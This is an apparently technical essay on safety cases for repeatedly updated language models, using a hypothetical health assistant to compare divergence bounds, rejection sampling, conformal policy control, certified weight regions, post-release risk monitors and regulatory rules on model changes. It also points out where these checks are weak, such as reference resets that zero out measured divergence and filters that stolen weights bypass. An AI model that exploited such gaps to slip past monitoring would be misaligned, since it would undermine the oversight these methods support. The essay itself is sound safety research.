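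The Anchored Decoding paper tested six pairs of models, each with a risky model and a safe one, on passages from 16 copyrighted novels and measured how much of the original text each continuation reproduced. It counted a setting as highly protective if it closed at least 75 per cent of the gap in copying between the two models. One pair combined Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters trained by the same team. With the best highly protective settings for this pair, 53 per cent of the claims in generated biographies had support and fluency was 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 9 per cent and 3.0 for the safe model alone. The best rival method with the same level of protection reached 44 per cent and 3.8. Telling the risky model not to reproduce copyrighted text had almost no effect on copying. Anchored Decoding made generation only about 1.1 times slower, because the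 safe model was so much smaller.

This is good evidence that staying close to a safe model reduces copying, but the theorem explains little of the reduction. One of the highly protective settings allowed 1.5 nats per token, or 300 nats for a 200-token passage from a novel. If the safe model gives each token a probability of one in 20 on average, the whole passage has a probability of about $e^{-599}$, and a KL limit of 300 nats still allows the constrained model to reproduce it half the time. The measured reduction was much larger than this limit guarantees, so it must come from how the method behaves on real text.

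### The maximum-divergence version

He and colleagues also derive a version that limits maximum divergence. Its next-token probabilities are

$$P_t(y)=\min\!\big(a\,R_t(y),\;e^{k_t}Q_t(y)\big)$$

where the number $a$ makes them add up to one. No token can become more than $e^{k_t}$ times as likely as under the safe model, and the risky model decides how to use the room below that ceiling. The budgets add up as before, so no complete text can become more than $e^K$ times as likely.

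For the passage from the novel, a budget of 300 nats now means a probability of at most $e^{-299}$, or about 10⁻¹³⁰, whereas the KL version allowed one half. Even a huge budget gives real protection against long verbatim copying, because the safe model is so unlikely to write the passage by chance. But recommending a fatal dose takes only a few words, and a reference model may do it once in a million answers. A budget of 300 nats then allows the probability of that harm to reach 1 under either version.

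He et al. prefer KL because copyright disputes usually concern overall similarity, and they think a worst-case limit is too restrictive for that. In their tests, the maximum-divergence version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. A safety case about rare harm has to use the maximum-divergence version with much smaller budgets. Keeping an answer's probability within a factor of 2.5 allows only 0.92 nats for the whole text. The smallest budget in their tests was 0.1 nats per token, which adds up to 20 nats over 200 tokens, or a factor of nearly 500 million.

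Small budgets also suppress true facts that are missing from the safe model. When He and colleagues asked for a biography of the South Korean singer IU, the safe model described an American man. With 0.5 nats per token, the combined model correctly called her a singer and actress but said she was born in Los Angeles. It gave her birthplace as Seoul once the budget reached 1 nat. Across the biographies they tested, a larger budget improved accuracy fastest for well-known people. A health assistant with a small budget would likewise suppress facts about a rare disease that only the updated model had learned about.

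For limits as tight as the assistant's, checking complete answers also wastes less of the allowance. At each step, the token method deducts the largest increase in probability among all possible next words, even if the model then picks a different word. The rejection rule counts only the words in the answer, so increases and decreases in their probabilities can offset each other. But the user has to wait until the answer is complete.

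### Letting data from the reference set the limit

The rejection rule leaves the company to choose $c$. A cautious choice assumes that every harmful answer has become $c$ times as likely, even if the update made most of them rarer. Prinster and colleagues instead choose the limit by looking at what the update did to answers already labelled harmful or harmless. They use the same reweighting as importance sampling, this time to estimate the new policy's average loss from the reference's answers:

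$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\ell(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,\ell(y)\right]$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the loss from an answer, such as 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. Suppose a million reference answers include four harmful ones, and the update makes each harmful answer half as likely. The estimated risk falls from four in a million to two, whereas a fixed ratio limit of 2.5 would give an upper bound of ten in a million.

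Their method, conformal policy control, has four steps.

1. Collect answers from the safe policy, with their losses, and set some aside for calibration.
2. Ask the user for a tolerance $\alpha$, the highest acceptable expected loss.
3. Begin with a very low ratio limit, which makes the new policy nearly identical to the safe one, and raise it gradually. At each value, reweight the calibration answers to estimate the loss, with a margin for the answer still to come. Stop before the estimate exceeds $\alpha$.
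4. Use rejection sampling to hold the new policy to the chosen limit.

The search starts at the safe end and requires every limit along the way to pass. If the company instead estimated the risk at every limit and took the loosest that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose risk it had underestimated by chance. Earlier theory required the loss to keep moving in the same direction as a single setting increased, which may not be true of a policy. Prinster and colleagues replace that requirement with conditions on how smoothly the losses vary and how little the calibration depends on any one example.

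The reported experiments cover three tasks. The first, medical question answering, aimed to limit the share of false claims among those the system kept. It tested the more general statistical result, not the control of a policy. In the second, a system chose which examples to learn from next while obeying a safety constraint. In the third, a model proposed biological sequences that had to be feasible to make. Moderate risk limits sometimes improved the results on this third task because the model wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences. This is an advantage over a penalty whose weight has to be found by trial and error.

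The health assistant's harms are rare, however, so the method has few harmful answers to reweight. If the reference's calibration answers include none, the estimate is zero at every ratio limit, and only the safety margin restricts the choice of limit. Standard conformal risk control, on which the method builds, sets that margin by counting the next answer as a full loss. A tolerance of one in 100,000 then requires at least 100,000 calibration answers, even if all are harmless.

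The guarantee also differs from that of a clean test. Conformal risk control limits the expected loss averaged over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn, but the company draws only one. If the average risk is at most 10⁻⁵, there could still be a 5 per cent chance that this sample led to a policy with a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁴. To turn the average into a 95 per cent confidence limit of 10⁻⁵ without further evidence, the company would have to set $\alpha$ at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and collect at least two million answers.

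The method also assumes a stationary environment, in which the mix of questions and the consequences of each answer stay the same. Prinster and colleagues point out that an agent can calculate exactly how a new policy would change its own actions, but not how the world will respond to them. The ratio $P(y)/Q(y)$ corrects only for the change in the agent's actions. If a new virus changes what users ask about, the old calibration answers are no longer a fair sample.

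### Certifying a region of weights

All of these methods supervise a model's outputs while it runs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead restrict the model's parameters to a certified region, which they call a locally invariant domain. Any update that stays inside this region meets a requirement. The simplest such region is a box, which sets a minimum and maximum value for each parameter.

To find a box, they first state the requirement, for example that the error rate on a task must not exceed $\delta$. They then pass ranges of parameter values through the network to get an upper limit on the error of any model in the box. An optimizer enlarges the box while this limit stays below $\delta$. Later, whenever a training step produces parameters outside the box, the company moves them to the nearest point inside. For a box, this only requires resetting each parameter that is too high or too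 low to the limit it crossed.

The guarantee does not depend on the training data or the training method, so it holds even if someone chose the data maliciously. It also limits the updated model's error directly, without multiplying a reference risk by a ratio. But it does not cover how well the model learns the new task. A box that contains only the current parameters is safe but allows no learning, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest box they can certify. They can also favour directions in which the parameters matter little for the old task, or use a small sample of data from the expected new task.

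The certificate uses a finite set of test examples, so they add a statistical margin. A common margin for an error rate measured on $N$ examples, at 95 per cent confidence, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}$$

With 10,000 examples, this is 1.2 percentage points, which may be acceptable for a classifier's accuracy. Shrinking it to one in 100,000 would take 15 billion examples. The rule for clean tests requires far fewer examples if the certificate is perfect. Suppose the company fixes the box and then draws 300,000 new questions. If it can prove that no model in the box fails on any of them, it can be 95 per cent confident that every model in the box has a failure rate below one in 100,000. One test would then cover all future updates inside the box, as long as the mix of questions stayed the same.

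Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs, hate-speech classification and the adaptation of a model to other languages. They report that it prevented forgetting as well as or better than methods without guarantees. The requirement in these experiments was about accuracy, whereas a health assistant's would be about the probability of harm in a 300-token answer, where each token depends on all the earlier ones. The ranges tend to widen as they pass through a network, so the certified limit can become too loose to use even when every model in the box meets the requirement.

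Another branch of verification, called differential verification, proves a limit on the difference between two similar networks' outputs for every input in some region. Paulsen, Wang and Wang's *ReluDiff* (2020) does this to check compressed copies of a network, and its test networks had at most a few thousand neurons. If such a tool could handle language models, the company could verify a bound before release and would not need to check each answer. The proven limit would have to be very small. A model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. If every score changes by at most $\varepsilon$, a token's log probability can change by up to $2\varepsilon$. Keeping a 300-token answer's probability within a factor of 2.5 therefore requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0015 for every possible text.

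### Completing the health assistant's argument

The rejection rule is the method the company could use today, since it has both models. With repeated draws, a ratio limit of 2 and an acceptance rate of at least 0.8 on every question, the argument is as follows.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in risk | 2 ÷ 0.8 | 2.5-fold |
| Highest reference risk allowed | 10⁻⁵ ÷ 2.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
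| Clean answers needed with a perfect judge | 3 ÷ (4 × 10⁻⁶) | 750,000 |
| Clean answers needed if the judge catches 80% of harm | 750,000 ÷ 0.8 | about 940,000 |

Both numbers are smaller than the assistant's daily traffic. At the limit, the reference model would give four harmful answers a day and the updated model would give ten.

Each limit that comes from a test may be wrong, and the chances of error add up. Suppose the company tests the reference's risk and the judge's catch rate, and has 95 per cent confidence in each limit. The chance that at least one test gives a false limit is at most 10 per cent, whether or not the tests are independent, so the conclusion has 90 per cent confidence. If the company also estimated the acceptance rate at 95 per cent confidence, the figure would fall to 85 per cent. The ratio limit does not lower the confidence, because the rule enforces it on every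 answer.

To keep 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, the company has to divide the permitted 5 per cent among the tests. It can first remove the acceptance rate from the argument by showing a reference answer after each rejection. The risk can then rise threefold at most, so the reference's risk has to be below 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. That leaves two tests, each with an allowance of 2.5 per cent. In the rule for clean tests, the 3 then becomes 3.7 (the natural logarithm of 40). With a judge that catches 80 per cent of harm, the company needs

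$$\frac{3.7}{0.8\times 3.3\times10^{-6}}\approx 1.4\ \text{million}$$

clean answers. To support the 80 per cent, it also has to test the judge on known harmful answers. Catching 255 out of 300 would be enough at 97.5 per cent confidence. If a clinician checks the answers that the judge flags, the 80 per cent has to be their combined catch rate.

This confidence covers only sampling error. The argument also assumes that the 300 harmful answers resemble those the reference itself would give, and that the test questions match the mix that users ask. Harm must have a fixed definition that applies to single answers. If harm can arise from a combination of 20 answers, the permitted rise is a factor of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and the limit is useless. The software also has to compute the probabilities with the same temperature and other settings it uses to write answers. The company has no percentage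 for any of these assumptions that it could add to the other two, so it has to defend each one separately in the safety case.

The company can also undermine its confidence level by testing several candidate references and choosing one that passes. If it tests 20 candidates whose risk is just above the permitted level, each has nearly a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The company should choose one reference before testing and test it once, or divide the 2.5 per cent among all the candidates it intends to test.

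A sound reference may also fail. Its true risk must be about one in ten million, a hundredth of the tolerance, for it to have a 90 per cent chance of giving 1.4 million answers without the judge catching any harm.

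## What happens after many updates?

The health assistant's argument holds for any number of updates, as long as the company compares every new model with the one reference it tested. Developers often replace the reference with a more recent model, and each replacement weakens the guarantee. Under a KL limit of 0.1 nats per step, a harm with a one-in-a-million probability can become certain within eight updates. With limits on maximum divergence, the guarantee lasts longer because the limits add up across updates, but it too eventually becomes too weak to be useful. Even a fixed reference needs new tests as users' questions change, and repeated testing introduces errors.

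### How small steps add up

Suppose the company limits each night's KL divergence to 0.1 nats and then uses the new model as the reference for the next night. The first update can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to 1.2 per cent. The second night's limit is measured from the updated model, so the probability can rise to 8.7 per cent that night and to 24 per cent on the third.

| Updates, with the reference replaced each time | Highest risk, KL limit of 0.1 nats per step | Highest risk, maximum divergence of 0.1 nats per step |
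|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 2 | 8.7% | 1.2 in a million |
| 3 | 24% | 1.35 in a million |
| 5 | 66% | 1.6 in a million |
| 8 | 100% | 2.2 in a million |
| 23 | 100% | 10 in a million |

With a fixed reference, the first row applies however many updates there have been.

In the worst case, the third model is 2.7 nats from the original, although the three steps total only 0.3 nats. If KL limits could be added across steps, the risk after three steps would be at most 3.2 per cent.

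Cohen and colleagues prove that two policies can each have an arbitrarily small KL divergence involving a third and still be infinitely far from each other, as in the example of the doctors who never recommend a certain drug. In a chain of updates, however, every divergence averages over the newer model's answers. If each of these divergences is finite, no updated model can give an answer to which its predecessor assigned zero probability, so an infinite distance cannot arise.

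The distance can still be as large as one likes. Take an answer that the original model gives with probability $e^{-1000}$. The first update gives it once in 10,000 times, and the second gives it 2 per cent of the time. If the other answers keep their relative frequencies, the divergences are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1\,\|\,P_0)\approx 0.099,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2\,\|\,P_1)\approx 0.086,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2\,\|\,P_0)\approx 19.9$$

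Both steps meet a limit of 0.1 nats, but the divergence from start to finish is almost 20 nats. It would be larger if the answer were even less likely at the start.

Maximum divergence works better over many updates because it limits how many times more likely any answer can become, and these ratios multiply from one update to the next. If no answer becomes more than $e^{0.1}$ times as likely in any of three updates, none can become more than $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35, times as likely overall. At 0.1 nats a night, the total bound reaches the assistant's tolerance after 23 nights. To stay within that tolerance for a year, the company would have to ensure that no answer becomes more than 0.63 per cent more likely each night.

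Replacing the reference also compounds the increase in risk allowed by the rejection rule, which discards answers that an update has made too much more likely. In the version that shows a reference answer after each rejection, a ratio limit of 2 means the risk can at most triple. If the filtered system then becomes the next reference, the risk can be at most nine times the original after the second update and 27 times after the third. The rule discards answers but doesn't change the updated model itself, so if the company makes the unfiltered model its new reference, the original test no longer supports any limit on that model's risk.

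### Why developers move the reference

A fixed reference can hold back training. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with prolonged reinforcement learning and a small KL penalty. As training went on, the penalty came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. The researchers therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model from time to time and restarted the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters. They did this mainly when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

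The final model scored 14.7 percentage points higher than its starting point on mathematics and 13.9 points higher on coding. The resets often came with other changes, such as new training data, a penalty for answers that failed to end properly, or more sampled answers per question, so these gains are weak evidence that resetting alone helps. The second stage of training is better evidence because its set-up differed from the first stage's only in the reset, and scores that had begun to fall then improved. Even there, restarting the optimizer may have contributed to the improvement.

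The researchers found these resets especially useful after a sudden jump in KL divergence. That timing is awkward for a safety case, because the reset returns the measured divergence to zero after the kind of jump a safety engineer would want to investigate.

*DeepSeek-R1* instead reset its reference model on a fixed schedule. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. A developer who wants a change that large is unlikely to want a penalty for moving away from the starting point.

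Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer an explanation of why resets help. They construct a problem in which the base model already gives the best answer at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training with a KL penalty towards that model can still drive the best answer's probability almost to zero, even as the average reward rises. Training then stalls, and the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the required accuracy. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it has to be weak for the model to improve much. A weak penalty pulls the model back only after most of the fall in probability has happened.

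Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty, which keeps each stage of training short and stable, while the improvements accumulate over many stages. Huang and colleagues prove that this reaches a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, though the full proof covers only simplified models that learn weights on fixed features. They also show that if every stage reaches its exact optimum, the model after $t$ stages is

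$$P_t(y)\;\propto\;Q(y)\,e^{tR(y)/\lambda}$$

where $Q$ is the original model, $R$ the reward and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. A fixed reference with a penalty $t$ times weaker would give exactly the same result.

Under the formula, each reset raises the limit on how much more likely an answer can become. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.44, an answer can become at most 9.7 times as likely in one stage, which keeps the assistant within its tolerance. The limit is 94 after two stages and about 900 after three. If the reward model mistakenly favours a harmful answer, training can make that answer more likely again after each reset. Huang and colleagues guarantee that the best answers remain available, but this does not limit the harmful ones.

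The health company can use separate references for training and for the safety case. It can change the training reference as often as it likes. For the safety case, it keeps comparing every answer with the tested reference until medical advice has changed so much that it has to test a new one.

### When the test becomes old

Because the reference's risk depends on what users ask, a company that keeps the same reference for a year still has to test it again, and could do so continuously. Suppose the company has the reference answer 50,000 of each day's questions and keeps the results for 60 days, so that it always has three million recent answers. If an ideal judge finds no harm in them, the reference's average risk over those 60 days was at most one in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. But if a new kind of question appeared three days ago, only 150,000 of the answers come from the changed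 traffic, and they show only that the current risk is at most 20 in a million. A shorter window gives more recent evidence but a weaker limit. If a real judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of answers, a clinician can check the 500 flagged each day in a little over eight hours.

### Approving one update after another

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem, which they call bio-creep. A regulator may approve a new drug that is at worst slightly less effective than an existing one. If the next drug is compared only with that one, and so on, effectiveness can decline a little with each approval.

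Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, apply the idea to diagnostic software that keeps learning. Their policies approve an update if it is no more than a set margin worse on any measure and better on at least one. One policy compares each update with the first approved version, and another with the current version. Their example is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and detected 87 per cent of them. Under the second policy, with a margin of one percentage point, ten approved updates could reduce this to 77 per cent even with perfect measurements, provided each slightly reduced the number of false alarms.

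Measurements also have errors. If an update's risk is just above the permitted limit, a test at 95 per cent confidence passes it 5 per cent of the time. Over 12 independent monthly tests of such updates, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 46 per cent. With nightly tests, the company should expect about 18 wrong approvals a year. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not control errors across the whole sequence of updates. Two policies that did control them limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates. The simulations assumed that the patients and the data source stayed the same.

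The company can again divide the permitted error among the tests. The number of clean answers each test needs grows only with the logarithm of one over the error it is permitted. To keep 95 per cent confidence across a whole year, each of 12 tests needs about 1.8 times as many clean answers as a single test would, and each of 365 needs about three times as many. The company does not have to decide in advance when to stop testing. If test number $i$ receives a share $1/(i(i+1))$ of the permitted 5 per cent, the shares never total more than 5 per cent, and the thousandth test needs only 5.6 times as many clean answers as a single test would.

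Choosing among updates causes a different error. Suppose the company trains ten candidates, all with a true risk of ten in a million, and tests each on 300,000 answers. A typical candidate gives three harmful answers. The company picks the candidate with the fewest, which on average is only 0.7, so the chosen candidate's risk appears to be about 2.4 in a million. This apparent fourfold improvement comes entirely from luck. The company can remove the bias by testing the chosen candidate again on new answers. It also should not keep using the same test questions, since developers who see the results will gradually fit their updates to those questions. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing only on data collected after each update was proposed.

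### A safe region that shrinks

A company that certifies a region of parameters, rather than comparing outputs, need not worry about drift accumulating inside that region. Adding a requirement makes this harder. If one region keeps the model accurate on English text and another keeps it accurate on French, only parameters in both regions meet both requirements. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore take the intersection of the regions after each new task.

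Suppose the first requirement allows a parameter to take values from 0.2 to 0.8, the second from 0.5 to 1.1, and the third from 0.7 to 1.3. Only values from 0.7 to 0.8 satisfy all three. Adding a requirement can shrink this intersection or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it. If the model cannot learn a new task well enough inside the existing region, no certified region for that task will contain the model's current parameters. The algorithm stops when the intersection is empty.

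In the paper's experiments with handwritten digits, the model learned five pairs of digits in turn. In the two harder versions of the task, average accuracy fell as the number of pairs increased, both for the paper's method and for its rivals. Storing examples from earlier tasks helped a great deal. With those examples, the company can calculate a new region around the current parameters that satisfies all the old requirements together, instead of intersecting regions drawn around older versions of the model. In the hardest version, this method with 15,000 stored examples beat a rival that also used stored data.

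Larger networks leave less room for change from the start. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may have to stay almost frozen. They updated only a small final part of the model for the photographs and the language tasks. The certificates' chances of error also add up. If five requirements are each certified at 95 per cent confidence, the company can be only 75 per cent confident that all five hold.

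### A safety case that can be withdrawn

Since each premise can fail after release, the company needs to decide in advance what would make it withdraw its claim. A dynamic safety case connects the premises to measurements from the running system, so that a bad reading triggers a review or a withdrawal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a question that still needs technical and policy research. For the assistant, the main signals might be these:

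| Signal | Premise in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers reach users without the ratio check | The limit on divergence | Use the reference's own answers until engineers fix the fault |
| A new kind of question exceeds its permitted share of traffic | The reference's measured risk | Send these questions to a clinician and test the reference on them |
| Doctors discover that a common recommendation is dangerous | The definition of harm | Block the advice and search the stored answers |
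| An audit finds more missed harm than expected | The judge's catch rate | Recalculate the risk and withdraw the claim if it is too high |

Returning to the reference solves only the first problem. In the other three cases the reference may be unsafe, so the company needs another fallback, such as a clinician or a refusal to answer.

The audit shows how a signal can trigger automatic withdrawal of the claim. The company's argument relied on 1.4 million clean answers and a judge that caught 80 per cent of harmful ones. If the true catch rate is 60 per cent, the limit on the reference's risk rises from 3.3 to 4.4 in a million. The rejection rule can triple that limit to 13 in a million, which is above the tolerance. The claim then no longer holds, even though nobody has seen a harmful answer.

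Several groups have designed monitors for the risk itself. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes one by Zhang and colleagues that combines many automatic labels with a few true ones to calculate a lower limit on the current risk. The limit stays valid however often the company checks it. If it rises above the tolerance, the company has good reason to withdraw the assistant, but a low limit doesn't show that the assistant is safe.

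Rare harms are hard to monitor because each version of the assistant is in use for only a day. Suppose an updated version has twice the tolerated risk and gives 20 harmful answers. If users report one harmful answer in 100, there is an 82 per cent chance that the company receives no report before the next update replaces the model. Screening every answer would help, but a 1 per cent false alarm rate would leave clinicians with 10,000 answers to read every day, which would take 167 hours.

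Even with a perfect judge, the company would need three million clean answers to establish a one-in-a-million limit on a harm, and each version produces only one million. It can monitor the average rate over several versions, but that average may hide one bad version. If it needs direct evidence at that level about each version, it can update the assistant no more than once every three days.

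## Do regulators and safety engineers accept closeness to a reference?

Regulators often compare an updated system with a version they have already assessed, but statistical closeness alone is not enough evidence of safety under any of the rules below. The developer also has to provide evidence of the new version's performance, of whether its use has changed, or that the change was planned in advance. The European code of practice for the most advanced AI models comes nearest to accepting closeness, because it reduces some duties for a model that is about as safe as a reference model. Reliability engineers have a formal theory of replacing a system with one they believe is better. Under that theory, the old system's record counts for less in assessing the new one than one might expect.

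### Planned changes to a medical device

Suppose the health assistant counts as a medical device in the United States. Its manufacturer would normally need a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can instead submit a plan that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

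In principle, such a plan could cover nightly retraining. The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, reissued in August 2025, includes devices whose software updates itself automatically, under the name "continuous learning". The guidance is not binding, but it rests on a 2022 act of Congress that waives the new submission only for changes consistent with the authorised plan. The act also allows the FDA to set performance requirements for the changes and to require notification if the device stops working as intended.

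Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, summarises the evidence a plan should contain. The company states which parts of the model may change, how often, and whether the changes are automatic. It describes its test data, study designs, statistical plans and acceptance criteria. It explains how it will monitor the device in use and when it will return to an earlier version. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

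The main test is therefore whether the updated device's performance meets criteria that the company set in advance. A divergence bound would not replace such tests, but it could help the company with another requirement, which is to verify that a change does not degrade specifications it was not meant to affect. For example, if the company retrains the assistant to give better advice about asthma, it has to show that the assistant's advice about heart medicines has not become worse. A limit on how much more likely any answer about heart medicines can become would be useful evidence, provided the company had tested the old advice.

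This kind of evidence covers only the behavior that the training didn't target. The company would still have to test the new asthma advice directly, because a model can behave normally on other subjects and give bad advice on the subject it was trained on, as Anna and Ed's models did.

The plan also needs test data that the model has never trained on. For an assistant that learns from its users, yesterday's questions are the most representative test data available, but they are also the next training set, so the company would have to set some aside before each night's training. If it already reserves 50,000 questions a day to keep testing its reference, it could use those questions for this too.

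Another FDA rule addresses the problem of a moving reference. Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under an authorised plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. A competitor of the health company could not use the assistant's advice, after two years of small declines, as a lower standard for its own product. The rule does not stop all drift, however, because the competitor's product can become the predicate for a third product.

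### Changes under the EU's AI Act and in aviation

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, if the technical documentation describes the changes and how the system will be kept compliant.

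This test depends on planning, compliance and purpose, so it can give the opposite result from a divergence bound. If the health company began selling its assistant to hospitals as a tool for choosing drug doses, the purpose would change even though the model and every probability it computes stayed the same. An update could also move the model far from its reference without being a substantial modification, if the provider had planned for it and the system still complied. The provider could document the rejection rule as one means of ensuring compliance, but would still have to show that the resulting system meets the requirements, such as those for accuracy and risk management.

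Aviation guidance is more restrictive. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models trained offline and frozen at the time of approval. A system that kept learning in flight would fall outside that guidance, no matter how close its outputs stayed to the approved version's. An aircraft maker can still retrain a model on the ground, but the result is a new frozen version that needs its own evidence.

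### The European code for the most advanced models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has an explicit concept of a safe reference model. The Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The health company would not be among them, but the developer of a large model underneath its assistant might be.

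The chapter covers systemic risks, including help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each risk, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if both models meet certain criteria. These criteria resemble the premises of the argument from closeness but are looser.

| Premise of the argument from closeness | Nearest criterion in the Code | Main difference |
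|---|---|---|
| The reference's risk has a measured upper limit | The reference passed a full risk assessment, or was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 | An older model may never have had its risk measured |
| The harmful event is the same for both models | The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise | Scenarios take the place of a fixed set of outputs |
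| Divergence stays within a limit on the inputs met in use | The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher, within a negligible margin | Scores measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to give each answer |
| Proof or construction supports the limit | The developer knows of no difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk | An unknown difference may still exist |

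The Code has some protection against these weaknesses. A model cannot serve as a reference if there are other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour, and must allow a wide enough safety margin for missing information and measurement errors. Small gains in capability are acceptable if they do not materially increase the risk.

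Benchmark scores would be poor at detecting the assistant's rare harms. If a model answers about 70 per cent of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, chance alone can move its score by 2.8 percentage points in either direction. An update that raised the frequency of some harmful answer from one in a million to one in 1,000 would change only one of those answers on average. But comparing capability makes sense for the risks in the Code. A person who wants help with a weapon can keep asking, so whether a model can help at all matters more than how often it helps on the first attempt.

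A divergence bound would also be hard to combine with the Code's risk estimates. The developer has to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but may express the result as a category such as "moderate". The inequalities that link divergence to harm need a number. If a bound allows the probability of a harmful answer to rise 2.5-fold, the developer cannot tell from that whether a "moderate" risk is still moderate.

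Even a numerical limit, if enforced by filtering, would cover only part of the risk. The rejection rule restricts which answers leave the developer's servers but doesn't change the model's weights. If the weights were stolen or published, anyone who had them could run the updated model without the rule. The Code requires safety measures to be robust enough for the way a model is released, including against jailbreaks and attacks that fine-tune the model. But its examples of such measures include techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", so a verified bound could be used alongside other measures.

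A developer whose model is similarly safe has fewer duties, but it must still meet the main one, which is to assess the model fully before first placing it on the market. It does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators or give them free access after release. It also need not publish a summary of its report on the model or make the routine update that the most capable models need every six months.

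A later update needs another full assessment before release if it gives the developer reasonable grounds to think that the original safety justification has been materially undermined. Such grounds include new training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do, and a material change in how people use the model, even if the model stays the same. The developer can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate, but the Code gives at least 20 business days as an adequate period for evaluating most systemic risks. A developer that retrained every night would produce 28 versions in that time, so nightly updates are feasible only if most of them do not trigger an assessment.

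The reference can also change, because none of the Code's criteria ties a developer to one original model. A new model that completes a full assessment can become the next reference, so small increases in risk could accumulate. But each new reference needs its own finding that its risks are acceptable, which is considerably better than comparing each model only with its predecessor.

If a reference loses its status, perhaps because researchers discover a danger in it, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work the comparison had let it skip. The health company's numerical claim would fail immediately in the same situation. Even during those six months, the Code separately requires the developer to act if the new model's own risks are no longer acceptable, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

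### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

In *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020), Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Strigini and Xingyu Zhao studied how much an old system's record should count when a new one replaces it. They combine evidence about the old system with an assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement, and then with failure-free operation of the new system. Their approach is Bayesian, meaning that they revise degrees of belief in light of evidence, and conservative, meaning that they take the least favourable conclusion consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

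Suppose an assessor is certain that a new system is at least as reliable as the old one. Littlewood and colleagues show that the assessor will be too optimistic if they start with the same beliefs about the new system as about the old and then revise them as the new system runs without failure, even though this starting point seems cautious.

A simplified example with the health assistant shows why. Suppose the company is 95 per cent sure that the reference's risk is one in a million, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is one in 10,000. The tolerance is still one in 100,000. The company is also certain that the updated model is no worse than the reference, and it finds no harm in 100,000 answers drawn from the updated model.

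If the updated model had the same risk as a bad reference, it would produce 100,000 harmless answers in only about one in 22,000 tests. The shortcut therefore removes almost all of the company's doubt. But a model that is "no worse" than a bad reference could also have improved on it and still have a risk just above the tolerance. Such a model would still be unacceptable, yet it would pass the test 37 per cent of the time.

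The cautious calculation assumes that this happened whenever the reference was bad. Let $\theta$ be the company's confidence, before the new test, that the updated model is acceptable, $p$ the highest risk it would then have, and $t$ the tolerance. After $n$ clean answers, the company's confidence is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-p)^n}{\theta(1-p)^n+(1-\theta)(1-t)^n}$$

If the company is only 95 per cent sure that the update did no harm, the worst case is that the remaining 5 per cent of doubt falls entirely on cases in which the reference was good. That would reduce $\theta$ from 95 to 90 per cent.

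| Clean answers from the updated model | Shortcut | Certain that it is no worse | 95 per cent sure that it is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.9997% | 97.9% | 95.7% |
| 300,000 | Almost 100% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

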